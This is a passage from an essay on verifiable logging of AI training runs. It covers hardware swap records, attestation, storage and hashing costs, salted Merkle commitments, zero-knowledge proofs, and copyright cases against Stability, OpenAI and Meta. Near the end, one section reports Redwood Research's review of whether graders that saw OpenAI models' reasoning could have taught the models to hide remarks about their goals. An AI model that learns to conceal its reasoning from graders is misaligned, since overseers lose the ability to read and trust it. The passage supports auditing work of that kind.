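A routine swap of identical machines should not change the weights. The 15 healthy machines that Ma and colleagues used all gave exactly the same results for the same computation. That is a small sample, but Google also builds its training systems around strict repeatability. Its optical switches can replace a failed block of 64 TPUs with a spare from elsewhere in the same supercomputer without changing the logical layout.

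| Event | Record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New type of chip | Own entry | Arithmetic and memory may differ |
| Different number of chips or new layout | Own entry | Changes the order of additions, and sometimes the batch |
| New driver, firmware or compiler | Own entry | May change which algorithm runs |
| Lower numerical precision | Own entry | Changes the rounding |
| Move to another site or cloud provider | Own entry | Changes who controls the machines, and perhaps which law applies |
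| Group of chips leaves or rejoins | One bit per group per step | Changes the batch |
| Machine found to corrupt results | Own entry | May have damaged earlier weights |
| Identical machine from the spare pool | Daily summary | Should change nothing |

A program should check that a spare is identical before it counts the swap as routine, because a machine that has sat unused for months may have old firmware. Foreman's team checks software in a similar way. It merged 46 updates to its training framework in seven weeks, and after each one ran 50 training steps to confirm that the loss, gradient size and peak memory use exactly matched a baseline. A match is good evidence that an update changed nothing, although the test can't detect a difference that appears only later in a run.

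A daily summary could look like this (all values invented):

```
period           2026-03-02, 00:00 to 24:00 UTC
swaps            9 (memory 3, PCIe 2, network 2, unknown 2)
chip type        unchanged
layout           unchanged
software         unchanged (drivers, firmware, compiler)
site             unchanged
devices          sha256:5ad1...c6 (Merkle root of the device list)
```

### Does the log need every chip's identity?

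The device list in the last line contains each chip's serial number, its place in the layout, and the steps it worked on. Some verifiers will want all of it to check a compute claim. Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips and says that it did no secret training in March. Its logs list 6,000 chips in one run and 4,000 in another. If 1,000 serial numbers appear in both runs at the same hours, another 1,000 chips are unaccounted for. A verifier who had only the counts would miss this, because they add up to 10,000. Shavit's proposed inspections also need serial numbers, because an inspector who picks a chip has to find out what it was doing.

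A developer can copy serial numbers from a purchase order, so a list of them proves little unless each chip signs with its own key. A verifier also doesn't need chip identities to estimate the compute that went into a model, since the formula 6 × N × D uses only the number of weights (N) and tokens (D). The list goes out of date quickly. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures requiring vendor repair.

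The list also helps people trace faults. In May, one of Foreman's jobs stopped producing output after step 37. Half an hour later, a program shut it down. No error message identified the faulty machine, so the program replaced the first machine on a guess. The job then restarted and ran until its allotted time ended. The program may have removed a healthy machine and left the faulty one in place. If the log recorded only "one swap", nobody could later work out which jobs had used the faulty machine.

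The best compromise is for the developer to keep the full device list in the retained material and log only its Merkle root each day. The developer can then show the record for one chip without revealing the rest of its fleet, and a verifier checking a compute claim can ask for the whole list.

### What does hardware attestation add?

Measured boot is a common form of hardware attestation. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component on most server motherboards:

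1. When the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, beginning with the firmware.
2. The TPM combines each hash with the value it already holds: new value = H(old value + new hash). Software can add to this chain but can't rewind it without restarting the machine.
3. A verifier sends a random number, and the TPM signs it together with the final value. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old answer.
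4. The verifier compares the value with the one that approved software would produce.

Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe a demonstration that extends this chain to training. Their organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security, built AICert, a tool that fine-tunes a model on rented GPUs and uses a TPM to tie hashes of the training procedure and data to the finished weights.

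The article overstates the result by calling it "irrefutable proof of model provenance". AICert worked only for fine-tuning with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nobody outside the project had audited it, and it could not detect poisoned data. It relied on a virtual TPM, which the cloud platform provides, so a verifier has to trust the platform as well.

A TPM records what software the machine loaded, but does not stop an administrator from interfering with the job afterwards. Trusted execution environments, which Atlas uses, prevent the machine's operator from accessing the job's memory while the job runs. Together, they can establish that a genuine machine started with approved software and that its operator could not easily alter the job.

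Attestation still leaves much of the training unverified. A chip with a faulty multiplier has the same key and firmware as a healthy one, so it passes attestation. Some of the corrupting machines in Ma and colleagues' study had passed their initial checks and started to fail only after use in training. Attestation also doesn't cover machines that the developer leaves out, so it can't rule out extra training elsewhere. A standard TPM signature doesn't show which country the machine is in.

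### Where did the training take place?

The location of a training run can decide a legal case. In January 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a British company, over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of Getty's photographs without consent to train the model. Stability accepted that training had used at least some images from Getty's websites, so Getty did not need a log to prove this.

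But Getty had to show that the copying took place in the UK. According to the High Court of Justice's November judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty acknowledged that there was no evidence of this and dropped the training claim shortly before closing submissions in June 2025. The judge made no finding about where training took place, because Stability had not asked for one. The court's December ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), dismissed the claim and required the order to state that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided it.

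A company's address is a poor substitute for a record of where training took place. Stability was British, but the first version of Stable Diffusion came from an agreement with a researcher at a German university, who remotely used an Amazon computing cluster outside the UK. Stability said that training involved downloading the images to Amazon's storage and then copying them temporarily into the GPUs' memory. A log for a copyright dispute therefore has to record where the data was stored and prepared, as well as where the GPUs were.

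No other record can show where the run took place, because the same run on identical machines in London could produce exactly the same weights. A developer can type any country into a log, so someone else needs to confirm the entry. The cloud provider could sign a statement that links the machines' keys to a particular data centre. If such records had existed from the start, Getty might have learned in 2023 that its training claim would not succeed, instead of pursuing it for more than two years.

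Location may become less important in the UK. Getty also argued that the model's weights were an "infringing copy" because making them in the UK would have broken the law, wherever the training took place. The judge rejected this but allowed an appeal. Until the law is settled, a large run may need several location entries. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centres at once, so a single "site" field could not have covered the whole run.

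## How much storage and computation would the log need?

Most of the entries described so far take a few hundred bytes each. The files they point to, such as a training state, can take several terabytes, so total storage depends mainly on which files the developer keeps.

### A worked budget

This estimate is for a run that trains a model with 405 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. We assume 15 million tokens per step, which gives a million steps. Meta's run took 54 days on about 16,000 chips. If the example run does the same, each step takes 4.7 seconds. The training data is the 15 billion documents in a million shards from the earlier example.

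To decide how often a run should save a checkpoint, MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks, uses the rule of thumb that a crash should destroy at most 5% of the progress made since the previous crash. That requires about 20 checkpoints between crashes. For a run on 16,000 chips, this means 155 checkpoints a day, or one every 9.3 minutes. The example run would therefore save 8,370 checkpoints, about 120 steps apart.

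| Record | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration entries | 500 launches × 100 KB | 50 MB |
| Shard hashes | 1 million × 32 bytes | 32 MB |
| Batch hashes | 1 million × 32 bytes | 32 MB |
| Checkpoint entries | 8,370 × 1 KB | 8 MB |
| Document hashes | 15 billion × 32 bytes | 480 GB |
| Session recordings | 16,200 hours × 0.1 to 450 MB | 2 GB to 7 TB |
| Reinforcement-learning outputs | 10 million episodes × 40 to 400 KB | 0.4 to 4 TB |
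| Machine metrics | 16,000 chips × 50 readings × 8 bytes, every minute or every second | 0.5 to 30 TB |
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens × 4 bytes | 60 TB |
| One copy of the weights | 405 billion × 2 bytes | 810 GB |
| One full training state | 405 billion × 13 bytes | 5.3 TB |
| 1,000 full training states | 1,000 × 5.3 TB | 5.3 PB |
| All 8,370 training states | 8,370 × 5.3 TB | 44 PB |

The ranges for recordings, outputs and metrics are wide because they are based on assumptions rather than measurements. For recordings, the low figure is for plain terminal text and the high figure is for compressed video, both with 50 engineers logged in for six hours a day. The outputs row is based on episodes of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens each. Keeping every grader input could double the storage for outputs, and screenshots would add much more.

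The 13 bytes per weight come from MLCommons, whose benchmark uses a checkpoint of 5.29 TB for a model of this size. Most of the checkpoint is optimizer state. A common arrangement takes 14 bytes per weight: two for the weight the chips work with, four for a more precise copy, and four for each of the optimizer's two averages. The gap between 13 and 14 disappears if MLCommons counts in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger. Foreman measured 232 GB for a model with 20 billion weights, or 11.6 bytes each. Published sizes differ more for a model with a trillion weights. MLCommons gives 15 TB, while *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre* (Wilson and De Salvador, 2026) gives 18 TB for the same benchmark.

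The first four rows add up to about 120 MB. A thousand training states take up over 40 million times as much space. The document hashes are also large, but only their Merkle root has to be in the log. The developer can keep the hashes themselves with the retained material.

### The cost of keeping files

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that 81 TB of fast storage costs about $50,000 a year, or roughly $620 per terabyte. At that price, the example run's records would cost:

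| Retained for one year | Cost |
|---|---|
| The four small kinds of log entry | Under 10 cents |
| Document hashes | $300 |
| Training text | $37,000 |
| 1,000 full training states | $3.3 million |
| All 8,370 training states | $27 million |

Slower archive storage would be cheaper, but the proportions would stay the same. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume a training budget of $100 million for a run of this size. Keeping a thousand states for ten years would add about a third to that, and keeping every state would cost more than twice the training budget.

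There is therefore little reason to leave out log entries to save space. Storage depends mainly on which checkpoints are kept and for how long, and to a lesser degree on how much of the machine metrics and video is kept.

Writing the checkpoints adds no work, because the developer already saves them in case of a crash. It is also fast. According to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*, one of the laboratory's storage systems took less than ten seconds to write a full checkpoint of Llama 3's 405-billion-weight model. The checkpoints take up extra storage only after the point when the developer would normally delete them.

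### How much does recording slow a run?

Hashing the files takes little time. The example run has about 2,000 servers, so each holds about 2.6 GB of a checkpoint. A server that hashes one gigabyte per second would finish in under three seconds. Even if training paused for this, the pause would take up less than 0.5% of the time between checkpoints, and the servers can avoid it by hashing a saved copy in the background. A batch of 15 million tokens is only about 60 MB, so hashing it takes even less time.

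The slowdown becomes serious when a system records the computation inside each step. Atlas, which mostly tracks files and settings, slowed small jobs by less than 8%, while Liu and Sharma's fingerprints of every update caused slowdowns of up to 19%. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with a system built for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model and want to check the work.

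The system divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. It stores the numbers that pass between neighbouring blocks and, at regular intervals, the weights and optimizer state. A verifier can then have one block recomputed inside a trusted part of a processor, which doesn't need enough memory for the whole model.

| Model | Block size | Slowdown | Stored per 2,048 examples | Time to check one block |
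|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 seconds |

That is between 64 and 148 MB per training example, thousands of times the size of a typical example's text. Such volumes may be acceptable for a short fine-tuning job, but not for pre-training on 15 trillion tokens. The slowdown comes mostly from hashing, because training waits while the GPUs compute the hashes. The slowdown was smaller for the larger model, so these percentages probably overstate it for a model with 405 billion weights.

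### Recording every layer at every step

The most detailed design proposed for a run of this size comes from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. They want a regulator to be able to check a training run without seeing the model, and they keep the storage manageable by hashing nearly everything and retaining very little. The design has five parts:

1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers a description of the training procedure, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the starting weights.
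2. At every step, the GPUs hash six tensors (arrays of numbers) in each layer of the model: the layer's input and output, three intermediate arrays that feed its attention mechanism, and the attention mechanism's output. The developer publishes the resulting roots in a hash chain.
3. Devices on the network cables hash the traffic between servers.
4. The developer keeps the weights from each of the last 100 steps. At 810 GB each, they take 81 TB.
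5. An auditor picks steps at random. The developer re-runs the chosen part and produces a mathematical proof that it matches the published hashes.

The network devices matter because the developer produces all the other hashes and could invent a consistent set for a computation that never happened. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the devices. But the devices can't monitor traffic between GPUs inside one server, and nobody has yet built an open, verified device that is fast enough.

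#### How much would the hashes take?

The model has 126 layers, so six roots per layer make 756 roots, or about 24 KB per step. Over a million steps, that comes to 24 GB, which is easy to store.

The amount of data to hash is much larger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate 35 GB per step, but their array sizes correspond to a single sequence of 2,048 tokens. A step of 15 million tokens has about 7,300 times as many, which makes about 260 TB. Split across 16,000 chips, that is about 16 GB each. At the paper's rate of 80 to 120 GB per second, hashing it would take 0.13 to 0.2 seconds of a 4.7-second step. The GPUs can do much of the hashing alongside the training, so it still seems practical with this much data.

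#### The price of exact repetition

The design's estimated total slowdown is about 2–10%. Most of it comes from determinism, which means making the chips add numbers in the same order every time. Chips normally add partial results in whatever order they arrive, because waiting for a fixed order takes time.

| Part of the cost | Share of training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100 GPUs |
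| Hashing six tensors per layer | 0.5–1.5% | Target for an improved program; a simpler one added 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing 100 copies of the weights | Under 0.1% | Estimated |
| Proofs for about 10,600 checks | 0.33% | Estimated for a run of 100,000 steps |

The measured computational overhead of determinism rose with sequence length, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 3.9% at 4,096 and 8.2% at 8,192. The main cause is the backward pass through the attention layers. Runs with long documents could therefore have an overhead above 8.2%.

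The test also didn't cover the harder case where a run splits each layer among the GPUs in a server, as large runs usually do. The GPUs then have to combine their results at every layer. For large messages, the two repeatable ways of combining them lost 64% and 89% of the bandwidth. The paper suggests that the better one could add 6–10% to the time per step, but expects that the GPUs could avoid most of this delay by computing while they communicate. If they couldn't, the total increase might approach 20%. A custom program for combining the results could remove the problem, but it doesn't exist yet.

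Some developers, such as Microsoft AI, already do the extra computation that determinism requires, so a log would not add to it. Reproducibility also helps engineers find faults, so it would be unfair to attribute all of that computation to the log.

#### What the design doesn't cover

The design applies only to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, the log would also have to commit to the choice of experts for each token. The design also does not cover reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres.

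The proofs are the most speculative part. Nobody has produced a proof of this kind for the backward pass of a full language model, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. They estimate a working version would take about three years. A developer could adopt the published roots and the exact repetition much sooner, and let an auditor check the steps by rerunning them instead of relying on proofs.

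### Ways to store less

#### Keeping a random sample

To save space, a developer can keep only the segments that a public random draw selects, as Nguyen and colleagues propose. Suppose the developer in our example holds a draw every 10,000 steps and keeps one 120-step segment each time. That leaves 100 segments, each with a full state at the start and the weights at the end. They take about 610 TB instead of 44 PB, though the developer also needs about 440 TB of working space for the checkpoints awaiting the next draw.

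Sampling weakens the procedure claim against small changes. The sample would almost certainly include a tampered segment if someone had altered a tenth of them, but the chance is only 1.2% if they had altered just one. The descent claim has the same weakness, since someone could insert edited weights in a single segment. Sampling also makes accidents harder to investigate, because the checkpoint just before a fault is unlikely to have been kept.

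Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design limits storage further by keeping weights only for a 100-step window, which covers less than eight minutes of training in the example run. An auditor can check an older step only if the developer kept other checkpoints from which to rebuild it. Otherwise, the auditor has to choose steps during the run, and the developer has to set aside the chosen weights before overwriting them, because proving a full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. The window also omits the optimizer state, which a verifier needs to check the update to the weights.

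Jin and colleagues point out that checking during the run also lets the party being checked watch which blocks the verifier selects, and then cheat where checks seem less likely. They recommend waiting until training has finished where possible. If the developer keeps only a short window, the verifier can't wait and should at least select blocks uniformly at random.

#### Using coarser records

Hashing whole shards instead of documents cuts 480 GB of hashes to 32 MB. But the developer could then no longer prove that an article was in the data without revealing its whole shard, or prove that an article was absent. Saving $300 a year isn't worth that loss. If space is short, the developer can delete the document hashes and recompute them when someone asks, as long as it still has the training text.

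In Jin and colleagues' system, going from the smallest blocks to the largest cut storage for the 14-billion-weight model by 41% and reduced the slowdown from 28% to 11%. However, each check took four times as long, and rounding errors could build up over more steps. The verifier then has to accept larger differences, which weakens the procedure claim because larger deviations by a cheat could also pass.

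#### Deleting more as time passes

A developer can keep many files at first and thin them out later. A schedule for the example run could look like this:

| Period | Files kept | Space |
|---|---|---|
| First day after each save | Every checkpoint | 0.8 PB |
| Until a year after release | One full state every 1,000 steps | 5.3 PB |
| From one to three years | The same checkpoints, weights only | 0.8 PB |
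| From three to ten years | 50 full states, chosen before the thinning | 0.3 PB |

The 50 full states also have to survive the second thinning, and keeping them adds about 0.2 PB in years one to three. They should include the starting state, the final state and the states where branches began. The log keeps every hash throughout, so the schedule affects only the retained material.

Removing the optimizer state saves 85% of the space. A verifier can still use the remaining weights to test how the model behaved at that point, or to look for signs that it had recently memorised the listed data. But as *DataStates-LLM* (2026) notes, a successful restart needs the optimizer state too.

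Tiered retention mainly weakens procedure and descent claims that someone disputes late. After three years, the nearest full states would be about 20,000 steps apart. Re-running that interval would take the original cluster about a day and would cost around $2 million if the whole run cost $100 million. A developer who expects a lawsuit over a particular phase should exempt that phase's checkpoints from the schedule. The exemption and every deletion each need a log entry so that a verifier can tell routine thinning from destruction of evidence.

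#### Recomputing instead of storing

If training is exactly repeatable, a developer can delete a checkpoint and recreate it from an earlier one. Liu and Sharma give a formula for how often to save a state when a verifier will ask for some steps again. The average extra time per step is

γ/N + ½ × ε × p × (N − 1)

where γ is the time to save a state, ε the time to repeat one step, p the share of steps that the verifier checks, and N the number of steps between saved states. A larger N means fewer saves but longer repetitions. The total is lowest when

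N = √(2γ / (ε × p))

The solution printed in the paper is slightly different but gives almost the same value when checks are rare. If saving a state takes as long as six steps and the verifier checks one step in 10,000, the best spacing is about 350 steps. The example run already saves a checkpoint every 120 steps in case of crashes, so it doesn't need to save more often for the verifier.

The formula accounts for time but not the cost of storing the files. If a million-step run costs $100 million, re-running 1,000 steps costs about $100,000. Keeping one full state costs about $3,300 a year, so deleting it is cheaper if the chance that someone will need it in a given year is below about one in 30. For most checkpoints, that chance is probably far lower.

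Recomputing makes the procedure claim depend on equipment as well as files. Jin and colleagues require the same hardware and software for an exact match, and in ten years the developer may no longer have the chips. The claim therefore weakens each time the developer replaces a cluster. Reinforcement learning outputs are even less suited to recomputing, because an episode may have depended on a web page that has since changed. Storing the text of all 10 million episodes would cost at most about $2,500 a year, so the developer should keep it.

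## Which records are too sensitive to show, and what can be checked without showing them?

Secrecy can be a good reason to leave an entry out of the log, though storage rarely is. Even small entries could help a competitor repeat the run, or could show a court which books were in the training data.

| Record | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|
| Configuration and code | Copy a training recipe that took many failed runs to find |
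| Data manifest | Sue over the listed works, learn who licensed what, or find private details about people |
| Reinforcement-learning records | Copy the tasks and graders, or learn how much training the developer did |
| Checkpoints | Run the model, perhaps in a version from before its safety training |
| Session recordings | Reuse passwords, or watch how individual employees work |
| Hardware records | Find machines with outdated firmware, and the buildings they are in |

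Some of these records become less sensitive with time. A list of machines with outdated firmware helps an attacker find targets, but it is mostly useless once engineers have updated the machines, so the developer can show it then. A training recipe may stay valuable for a year or two, and personal data in a manifest can stay sensitive for a person's lifetime.

The reasons for secrecy also differ. A developer hides its passwords to protect the run, but it might hide a pirated dataset to protect itself from the people whose work it copied. A court may order it to disclose the dataset.

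### The deleted books in the OpenAI case

In 2018, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis (LibGen). OpenAI turned the books into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and then deleted in mid-2022. The judge in the resulting copyright case gives this history in *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026).

Authors began suing OpenAI in 2023. When they asked for the two datasets, OpenAI's lawyers replied that the company had deleted them because it no longer used them. OpenAI later recovered versions of both and handed them over, but the authors say these versions are incomplete.

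A Merkle root and a document count, logged before training, could have settled that dispute. OpenAI would have hashed the recovered documents, rebuilt the tree and compared the roots. If the roots had differed, the stored document hashes would have shown how many documents were missing.

The two sides also fought over why OpenAI had deleted the data. OpenAI first said it had done so because the data was not being used, then withdrew that statement and said its reasons were covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI had given up the privilege. Stein overturned this in February, so the lawyers' messages stay secret. But he held that the withdrawn statement had never been privileged, because it revealed no legal advice. By the same reasoning, a log entry with the date of a deletion and an engineer's reason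 for it would probably not be privileged.

A developer might therefore prefer not to have such a log. *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation Entry 996* (2025), a filing by the writers suing OpenAI, states that the company's internal names for the datasets were "LibGen1" and "LibGen2". An honest source field in the manifest would have recorded the same source. Under US law, a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, while a successful good-faith defence can reduce the award to $200. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the court has yet to decide whether the training was lawful.

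Missing records didn't keep OpenAI's affairs private. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over staff messages about its training process and its deletion of data. Those messages probably revealed more than a few log entries would have.

Meta is in a similar position. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that in October a judge ordered Meta to name everyone who had approved certain downloads from pirate libraries, and to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of such data that it deleted in July 2023. According to PayAuthors' *Authors say Meta has produced no server command logs from its torrenting* (2026), authors also say that Meta has ignored two orders to produce the commands typed on its servers,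 while Meta says it is still searching. With signed entries for acquisitions and approvals, Meta could have answered most of these questions.

The same October order shows how courts protect secrets. The judge will read some redacted documents from Meta's data catalogue in private. He also told the plaintiffs to destroy unredacted copies of a licence between Meta and Fox Corp., which they had received by mistake. A commitment would let the plaintiffs confirm that the judge had read the same document that Meta logged years earlier, which redaction alone does not allow.

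### How a plain hash can give a document away

A hash hides a document only from people who can't guess its contents. If a developer publishes the hash of every training document, anyone who holds a leaked medical report can hash it and look for a match. They don't even need the document if there are few enough possibilities to try them all. A computer that tries 10 million hashes a second can test every nine-digit identity number in 100 seconds.

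Configurations are open to the same attack. If a competitor knows all but three settings and can think of 100 plausible values for each, there are only a million combinations to try.

Publishing only the Merkle root of a large dataset is much safer, because someone would need every document under it to test a guess. But each inclusion proof reveals other hashes. In the first section's example, the developer proves that shard C is in the list by handing over C, h12 and h4. h4 is the hash of D, so the verifier can use it to test guesses about D.

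### Adding a salt to each leaf

To prevent this, the developer adds a different random salt r to each document D before hashing it:

leaf = H(r + D)

With a 32-byte salt, someone who guesses the right document still has to find the right salt among 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, which is too many to search. To open the commitment, the developer gives the verifier the document, its salt and the hashes that connect the leaf to the root. The verifier recomputes the root as before.

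Each leaf needs its own salt. If the whole dataset shared one salt, the first verifier to receive it could test guesses against every other leaf they saw.

The developer must keep each document's exact bytes and its salt. For 15 billion documents, the salts take up 480 GB, as much as the document hashes. Deriving all the salts from one secret key would reduce this to 32 bytes, but anyone who stole the key could test guesses against any leaf, and a developer who lost it could not open any leaf. The developer also could not delete one document's salt and keep the rest, which is a problem when a document has to be erased.

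#### Opening one setting

A developer can also build a small salted hash tree for each configuration, with one leaf per setting. Suppose Marin had done this for a configuration with 1,000 settings, and wanted to show an auditor that it had lowered the gradient limit from 1.0 to 0.2 and changed nothing else. It would reveal the old and new leaves for that setting, along with the ten hashes that connect them to their roots. If the same ten hashes lead from the old leaf to the old root and from the new leaf to the new root, every other setting is unchanged. The auditor would learn the two limits without seeing the other settings, such as the learning rate.

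This works only if the unchanged settings keep their salts. With fresh salts at every launch, identical configurations would have different roots.

#### Proving exclusion without revealing the neighbours

The exclusion proof described earlier reveals the text hashes on either side of the gap where the hash of a newspaper's article would be. Those hashes have no salt, so the newspaper could use them to test guesses about two other documents.

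Meiklejohn and colleagues avoid this with a verifiable random function, a calculation that only the holder of a secret key can do but whose result anyone can check:

1. The developer uses the key to compute a random-looking position for each document, and stores the document's salted hash there.
2. The newspaper submits its article.
3. The developer computes the article's position and proves that it is the correct one.
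4. A Merkle proof shows whether that position is occupied.

The proof may reveal neighbouring positions and salted hashes, but these can't be used to test guesses. In tests, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and proofs took tens of microseconds. If the time grew in proportion, committing to 15 billion documents would take about four hours.

The developer could cheat by storing the article in the wrong position, so an auditor who has the key and the documents has to check the positions. The developer should also limit how many questions anyone can ask, because someone who can ask about a billion identity numbers can learn which ones are present without breaking the hashes.

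### What timing, counts and sizes reveal

Salts hide the content of entries but not their existence. If K2-Horizon's developers had published a salted entry for each launch, competitors could have seen more than forty restarts in quick succession and concluded that the run was in trouble. If a log showed a burst of deletions the day after someone filed a lawsuit, readers could just as easily conclude that the developer was destroying evidence.

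Proof and checkpoint sizes also reveal information. An inclusion proof with 34 hashes implies a dataset of between 8.6 and 17.2 billion documents, if the tree is ordinary. Encrypting a checkpoint doesn't hide its size, and an 11.5-terabyte checkpoint at 12 bytes per weight suggests a model with about 960 billion weights.

The developer can hide most of this by publishing one root a day at a fixed time, even when nothing has happened, and by padding trees and files to standard sizes. The developer must also commit to a count of the real entries, because otherwise an auditor couldn't tell a dummy from an entry that the developer refuses to open. Daily publication gives a dishonest developer up to 24 hours to rewrite that day's entries. Sending hourly roots to an auditor who keeps them confidential would shorten this period without revealing anything to competitors.

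### Four ways to let someone check

The developer can publish only roots, open selected entries to an auditor, let inspectors examine everything at a secured site, or produce zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. The table shows how far each option can support the six claims.

| Claim | Public roots only | Selected entries | Secured site | Zero-knowledge proofs |
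|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | A released file matches a logged hash | Entries form an unbroken chain | Re-run segments match | Small fine-tuning jobs |
| Data inclusion | No | Yes, if the batch entries are true | Yes, with re-runs | Small fine-tuning jobs |
| Data exclusion | No | Exact copies, if the batch entries are complete | Passages and some paraphrases too | Exact copies, in small fine-tuning jobs |
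| Procedure | No | Recorded settings | Recorded settings and sampled re-runs | Small fine-tuning jobs |
| Compute | No | An estimate for the logged run | A better estimate, with device lists | The proven run only |
| Authorisation | No | Recorded approvals | Approvals and session recordings | At most, that an approved key signed |

Public roots prove little by themselves, but they stop the developer from changing its records before someone uses another route. The only direct check is on a released file, and it requires an unsalted hash of the weights. This hash reveals nothing, since anyone with the file can compute it.

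Opening selected entries suits narrow questions, such as whether anyone approved Sunday's restart. As with re-run segments, the auditor should choose the entries after the developer has published the roots.

This method works less well when the evidence is inside a document. In September 2025 a judge ordered Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata of two book datasets, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). A publisher looking for song lyrics needs to search inside the books, so a proof that a particular book is absent doesn't help much.

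For such searches, a secured site is better. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could give the verifier only hashes of the data and weights, and supply the full files on a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Inspectors could search the text, re-run segments and leave with only an agreed result, such as "no match found". The developer should salt the hashes, because the plain document hashes that Choi and colleagues propose would let the verifier test guesses about the data off-site. The developer also has to trust the inspectors not to remember too much of what they see.

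Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for that trust, but they are still practical only for small jobs. Akgül and colleagues' system proves that a fine-tuned model came from a public starting model and a committed dataset, and that training respected quotas, such as a limit on data from one source. It can also hide which examples went into each batch. The final proof is 4–6 MB, and a verifier can check it in less than 200 milliseconds, but generating it takes 17 to 31 seconds for each training step. The system trains only small add-ons to the model, and its simplified arithmetic made the model's predictions slightly worse.

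Pre-training is far harder to verify with proofs. Meiklejohn and colleagues found no proof system that had scaled to large models with reasonable proof sizes and running times, and the one Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed has not been built. For a large run today, the realistic options are to disclose selected log entries or to have the records checked at a secured site.

### The figure that OpenAI kept secret

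Secrecy can also prevent reviewers from judging a safety problem. After OpenAI disclosed that some graders had seen its models' reasoning, Redwood Research tried to work out whether this could have taught the models to hide things. OpenAI's measurements put a limit on how strongly the reasoning affected the scores, and published experiments give some evidence about how much training of this kind it takes to change a model's reasoning. But Redwood also needed to know how much reinforcement learning the models had gone through, which OpenAI left out because it was commercially sensitive.

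The estimate depends heavily on the missing token count. Redwood guesses that the run might have had ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader handled 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed its score 1% of the time, up to 1.5 billion tokens were affected. For a run of 100 billion tokens, the same calculation gives 15 million. Redwood considers it plausible that even the affected fraction involved more training than almost all the research on this question, and calls it "very hard" to set a limit.

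Redwood still mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that serious harm was unlikely, but said the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. OpenAI's staff also told Redwood that one worrying scenario was improbable, but could not share their reasons.

Readers also have to trust OpenAI's comparison of the number of affected samples in its experiments with the number in its released models. If the log had held a salted commitment to the number of affected samples, an auditor could have read the number and signed the comparison. OpenAI could also have used a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden number is below a stated limit. Range proofs are practical today because they involve only a few numbers, not the training itself.

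Neither method would have fully answered Redwood's question, because nobody knows how quickly a model learns to leave out rare remarks about its goals. A wide range, such as "fewer than a trillion tokens", reveals little but may be too loose to reassure anyone, and a range narrow enough to help a reviewer would also help a competitor.

### Erasing personal data from a log that nobody can edit

European data-protection law gives people the right, in some circumstances, to have a company erase their personal data, but removing an entry from an append-only log breaks the chain. The usual solution is to log only a salted hash and keep the content elsewhere. When a valid request arrives, the developer deletes the document and its salt, including any backups, and leaves the hash in place. Every other proof still works, because those proofs use only the hash. Without the salt, nobody can use the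 hash to test guesses about the content, although lawyers may still argue about whether the hash counts as personal data. Deleting the document doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

Other hashes can still help someone identify an erased document. If the developer hashed the raw text of each batch, someone with the rest of the batch could test guesses about the missing document. The developer should therefore compute batch hashes from the salted leaves. The public search table that Liu and Sharma propose is a harder case because it is meant to let anyone search for a passage. An erased page would remain searchable until the developer rebuilt the table without it.

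Once a document is erased, the developer can no longer open its leaf to show what the document contained or that it was licensed. A verifier also can't exactly repeat any training step that used it. If people had one document in 100,000 erased, and each of the 8,192 sequences in a Marin batch came from a different document, about 8% of batches would have a gap. A segment of 1,000 steps would lack about 82 of its 8.2 million sequences, so almost no segment of that length could be reproduced to the last bit. A check that allows small differences would probably still pass. Auditors who want exact matches should re-run segments soon after training, before erasures accumulate.

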